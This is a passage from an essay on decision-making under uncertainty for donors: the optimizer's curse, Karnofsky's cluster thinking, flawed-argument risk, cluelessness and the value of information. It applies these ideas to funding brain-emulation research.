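Nobody observes the true values, so a donor has to guess both variances. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies a correction of this kind to randomised experiments, where the changes that look good enough to launch tend to have inflated results. An organisation that runs many similar experiments can learn how much their effects vary, but a donor making a single decision about brain emulation can't.

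According to titotal, GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the optimizer's curse. It does discount some doubtful evidence, though. It multiplies the estimated effect of deworming on incomes by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to one experiment. titotal doubts that examining each charity separately is enough, but warns that a correction based on a bad guess could make the estimates worse.

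### Taking expected values literally

Holden Karnofsky made a similar argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to people who multiplied several rough guesses and treated the product as the expected value of a donation. He compared a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would sensibly trust the older one. A beer-rating site he cites adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, the average for all beers, to each beer's ratings. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred five-star reviews scores 4.88.

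Karnofsky applied the same reasoning to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger threatens to harm an enormous number of people unless given a few dollars. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the claimed value and the standard deviation of its error are both X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.01 for a claim of 100. On these assumptions, a more extravagant claim deserves less weight, and multiplying the claimed value by a cautious-looking figure such as 1 per cent would not reduce it nearly enough.

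Toby Ord replied that he agreed about adjusting estimates but not about using a normal prior in cases like the mugging. A normal distribution treats values far from the mean as practically impossible, so evidence can do little to change the conclusion. With a prior that allows for rare but enormous effects, claims of large effects are discounted less. The choice of prior matters for existential risk because people disagree about whether a few projects are thousands of times better than the rest.

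Ord also thought Karnofsky had shown only that people calculate expected values badly, not that they should stop maximising them. Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for Karnofsky and later co-founded Anthropic, saw the objection as practical. Maximising expected value may be the right goal, but the explicit calculation is too hard, so people may come closer to the goal with other tools.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the prior. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for charities that treat schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, and assumed that this figure was among the best 5 per cent. If the middle 95 per cent of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, a typical one saves a life for about $4,500. If they differ by a factor of ten, the figure is about $260. Two donors with the same evidence could therefore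 differ by a factor of 17 in the cost per life saved they expect from an unexamined charity.

### One model or several

Karnofsky's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (GiveWell, 2014) describes two ways of reaching a decision. Sequence thinking builds one model, puts a best guess into each step and accepts the result, as in the estimate for emulation. Cluster thinking looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits the weight given to any uncertain one, however large the numbers it involves.

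He compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. In his example, a sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice, then cuts the space estimate successively by 95 per cent for its speculative inputs, 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent for expert opinion and 95 per cent for the poor record of similar charities. Even after these cuts, which leave one part in 8,000, space research wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the one for vaccines. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one modest point in favour of space research and choose vaccines, because the other considerations favour them and are more reliable.

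Karnofsky's main argument for cluster thinking is that one badly wrong estimate can ruin a calculation that multiplies many together. He cites the economist Robin Hanson, who listed ten conditions that must hold for freezing one's body after death to be worthwhile, and gave each a probability between 50 and 80 per cent. At 65 per cent each, the chance that all ten hold is 1.3 per cent. If the probability of one is actually 1 in 100,000, the total falls to about 1 in 5 million. Karnofsky adds that good forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let the most extreme one dominate.

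But limiting the weight given to uncertain arguments also stops people from responding to real differences in scale. Karnofsky admits that cluster thinking could give "this organisation is better run" as much weight as "this goal is 200 billion times as important". Cluster thinking also favours conventional opinion. He was slow to accept that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, because the argument looked like a naive chain of logic. He recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice.

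That is a reasonable division of labour, but it still requires guesses. A donor has to decide how much weight to give each perspective, and those weights are harder for others to criticise than the inputs to a formula. As titotal notes, replacing a calculation with a gut feeling adds a new source of error and can make the optimizer's curse worse.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, this is the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the total chance is

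P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then 1 in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument.

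Most arguments probably have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 and 10 papers in every 1,000 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Mistakes can enter through the background theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Smith and Winkler made an arithmetical error in a simulation, and their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced the affected results without changing the general pattern.

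Long arguments are especially vulnerable to error. One safety study for a particle accelerator put the risk of a disaster at less than 2 in a billion per year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that a probability very close to zero has almost no room to fall. That is true of the chance of a catastrophe, but not of the net benefit of a grant, which can be negative. Another $100 million for emulation has an estimated benefit of 0.03 basis points. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the estimate omits an effect worth 10 basis points, good or bad. Including that effect changes the expected benefit to 0.13 basis points if it is good, or −0.07 if it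 is bad. A donor who doesn't know whether such omissions are usually good or bad therefore can't tell from the calculation whether the grant's expected benefit is positive.

### Not knowing whether a project helps

Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. James Lenman argued that we have almost no idea what our actions will lead to in the long run, and that this counts against consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves replied that this ignorance is harmless in many cases. Somebody who helps a stranger across a road may slightly change when the stranger's children are conceived, and so which people live for centuries afterwards. These effects could be enormous, but it is reasonable to ignore them because there is no reason to expect them to be better if the person helps than if they don't. Ord and colleagues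 apply the same reasoning to the possibility that dropping a pencil might somehow destroy the world, since not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

Complex cluelessness, as Greaves calls it, is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to expect an action to have large good effects and real reasons to expect large bad ones, and nobody knows how to weigh them. Funding brain scanning is a good example because it might help to produce a trustworthy emulation or a dangerous neuromorphic AI. A donor's inability to compare these possibilities doesn't mean they cancel out.

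*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction fails and that the problem is therefore more serious than she believes. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) thinks Greaves has identified something that orthodox decision theory can't handle.

One way to represent complex cluelessness is with a range of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose a donor can't say whether getting AI a year sooner would reduce existential risk by 4 basis points, roughly as in Beckstead's illustration, or increase it by 100. If the grant for emulation brings AI forward by a day, its net effect lies somewhere between a benefit of 0.04 basis points and a harm of 0.24. Under a common rule for such ranges, one option is better than another only if it is better throughout the range, so the grant is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. The two options aren't tied,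 because a small extra benefit would break a tie, whereas adding 0.01 basis points of benefit to both ends of this range would still leave neither option better.

The rule can permit choices that look plainly wasteful. Suppose one grant does 15 units of good if a certain theory is true and 10 units of harm if it is false, and a second grant does the reverse. The rule lets a donor with no idea whether the theory is true decline each grant when considering it separately, even though funding both would do 5 units of good for certain. Trammell gives a formal account of cluelessness that doesn't depend on imprecise probabilities, partly because some people doubt that such probabilities make any important difference to decisions.

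A range also omits outcomes that nobody has thought of, a problem philosophers call unawareness. Karnofsky expects most of the effects of donations to come from factors he hasn't considered. He gives weight to expert opinion and ordinary moral rules partly because following them has often turned out well for reasons nobody foresaw. This approach is useful for familiar kinds of projects but much less so for emulation, where experts disagree and there are no earlier cases.

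### What would justify an estimate?

A donor who can't verify an estimate can still make its mistakes easier to find. The simplest step is to give a range for each input. Suppose an estimate multiplies four inputs, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of three either way. If the errors are independent, some will offset others, and the product could easily be wrong by a factor of about nine. If all four inputs are three times too high for the same reason, such as the author's enthusiasm, the product will be 81 times too high.

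A break-even value often helps more than a better guess. Ord and colleagues used one to assess the risk of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. For illustration, they set the acceptable limit at 1,000 expected deaths out of a world population of 6.5 billion, which means the probability of disaster could be at most about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of a disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Nobody had a good argument that it was, so they called for further analysis without needing to estimate that chance themselves.

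The method is little help when the threshold falls in the middle of the plausible range, as it does for the harm from getting AI sooner. The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If the safety argument had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the threshold of 0.15 per cent would fall to 0.015 per cent.

Independent estimates add information that further work on the same model can't. In the earlier table, the shaky project had a corrected value of 120 and the solid one 148. Suppose four teams estimate the shaky project separately and get an average of 300. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is 75 instead of 150, k rises to about 0.31 and the corrected value rises to about 162, which puts the shaky project ahead. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all four teams read the same papers, the corrected value is only about 130. Even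 a thousand such teams would not bring it above 137. A second opinion is therefore most useful when it comes from someone who uses a different method, as Karnofsky also recommends.

### What a small study is worth

A study is worth paying for only if some possible result would change the decision. Suppose a $10 million programme of brain research would do 40 units of good if AI developers can't use its results, and 10 units of harm if they can. The donor's next-best use of the money would do 10 units of good, so the programme is 30 units better in the first case and 20 units worse in the second. If each case has a probability of 0.5, the programme does 5 more units of good on average than the next-best use.

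Before deciding, the donor could pay AI engineers $500,000 to test whether the results of similar earlier research help them improve their systems. Suppose this test would give the right answer 80 per cent of the time.

| Result of the study | Chance | Gain from funding the programme | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can't use the research | 0.5 | 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 20 = 20 | Fund |
| Developers can use it | 0.5 | 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10 | Decline |

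The study raises the expected gain from 5 units to 0.5 × 20 = 10 units. The extra 5 units are worth $5 million at the donor's usual rate, ten times the study's cost.

If the study were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because a bad result would reduce the expected gain from funding to exactly zero, which gives the donor no reason to decline. Even a study that was right 80 per cent of the time would be worth nothing to a donor who was already 90 per cent sure that developers can't use the research, because that donor would fund the programme whatever the study found. The 80 per cent reliable study would be worth most, 7.2 units, to a donor who saw a 40 per cent chance that developers can't use the research, the point at which funding the programme just breaks even.

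Donors should look for inputs that are close to the break-even value and that they can learn about. Karnofsky warns that these requirements often conflict, since the few inputs that dominate a model tend to be the hardest to investigate. Engineers can test whether a result is useful to them, but no affordable study will show how a powerful emulation would behave. The engineers' test might itself do some harm if they discovered something valuable and used it.

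### Waiting, hedging or acting

A donor who still doesn't know whether a programme would help could wait to find out. Suppose, in the same example, that the answer will eventually become known for free, but that each year there is a 20 per cent chance that it becomes too late to act. Knowing the answer today would be worth 0.5 × 30 = 15 units. Waiting four years for it is worth 15 × 0.8⁴, or about 6.1 units, which is more than the 5 units from funding the programme now. Waiting five years is worth about 4.9 units, slightly less than funding it now.

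The case against waiting is that the answer may never come. Funders will probably learn in time how useful brain research is to AI developers, but they may not learn who can be trusted with power. Waiting also has consequences, since other funders will carry on in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that people have no alternative to rough probabilities when doing nothing is one of the options.

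The donor could instead pay for work that would be useful either way, such as research on how to verify a halt to AI development. Suppose such a project would reliably do 4 units more good than the next-best use of the money. The brain research is then better only if the chance that developers can't use it is above 0.48. Few people could defend an estimate of 0.5 over 0.45, so it seems worth giving up one expected unit to avoid relying on that estimate.

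But a project may look safe only because nobody has examined it closely. The optimizer's curse applies to safety as much as to value, so a donor who picks the project with the fewest apparent drawbacks from a long list will tend to pick one whose drawbacks people have missed. The critic of partial emulations distrusts Byrnes's case for wiring maps for much the same reason. Safe projects may also achieve very little. If the reliable project were worth 1 unit instead of 4, a donor who chose it would give up most of the expected gain.

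A donor who makes many small grants has good reason to act on the best guess. If the errors are mostly independent, the grants that turn out better than expected will largely offset those that turn out worse, so the total will be close to the sum of the corrected estimates. This reasoning is much weaker for a single large grant, or for several grants that all rely on the same view of AI.

Acting on one's own estimate also fails when many donors consider the same harmful project, because only one of them has to misjudge it for it to be funded. If the project would do 20 units of harm, and ten donors estimate its value independently with errors that have a standard deviation of 50, the highest estimate will on average be about +57. Before funding a project, a donor should therefore find out who else has considered it and why they declined. Paying in stages, and agreeing beforehand what result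 would end the funding, also limits the loss from a wrong estimate. This gives less protection when the danger is a discovery, because published findings remain available after the grant ends.
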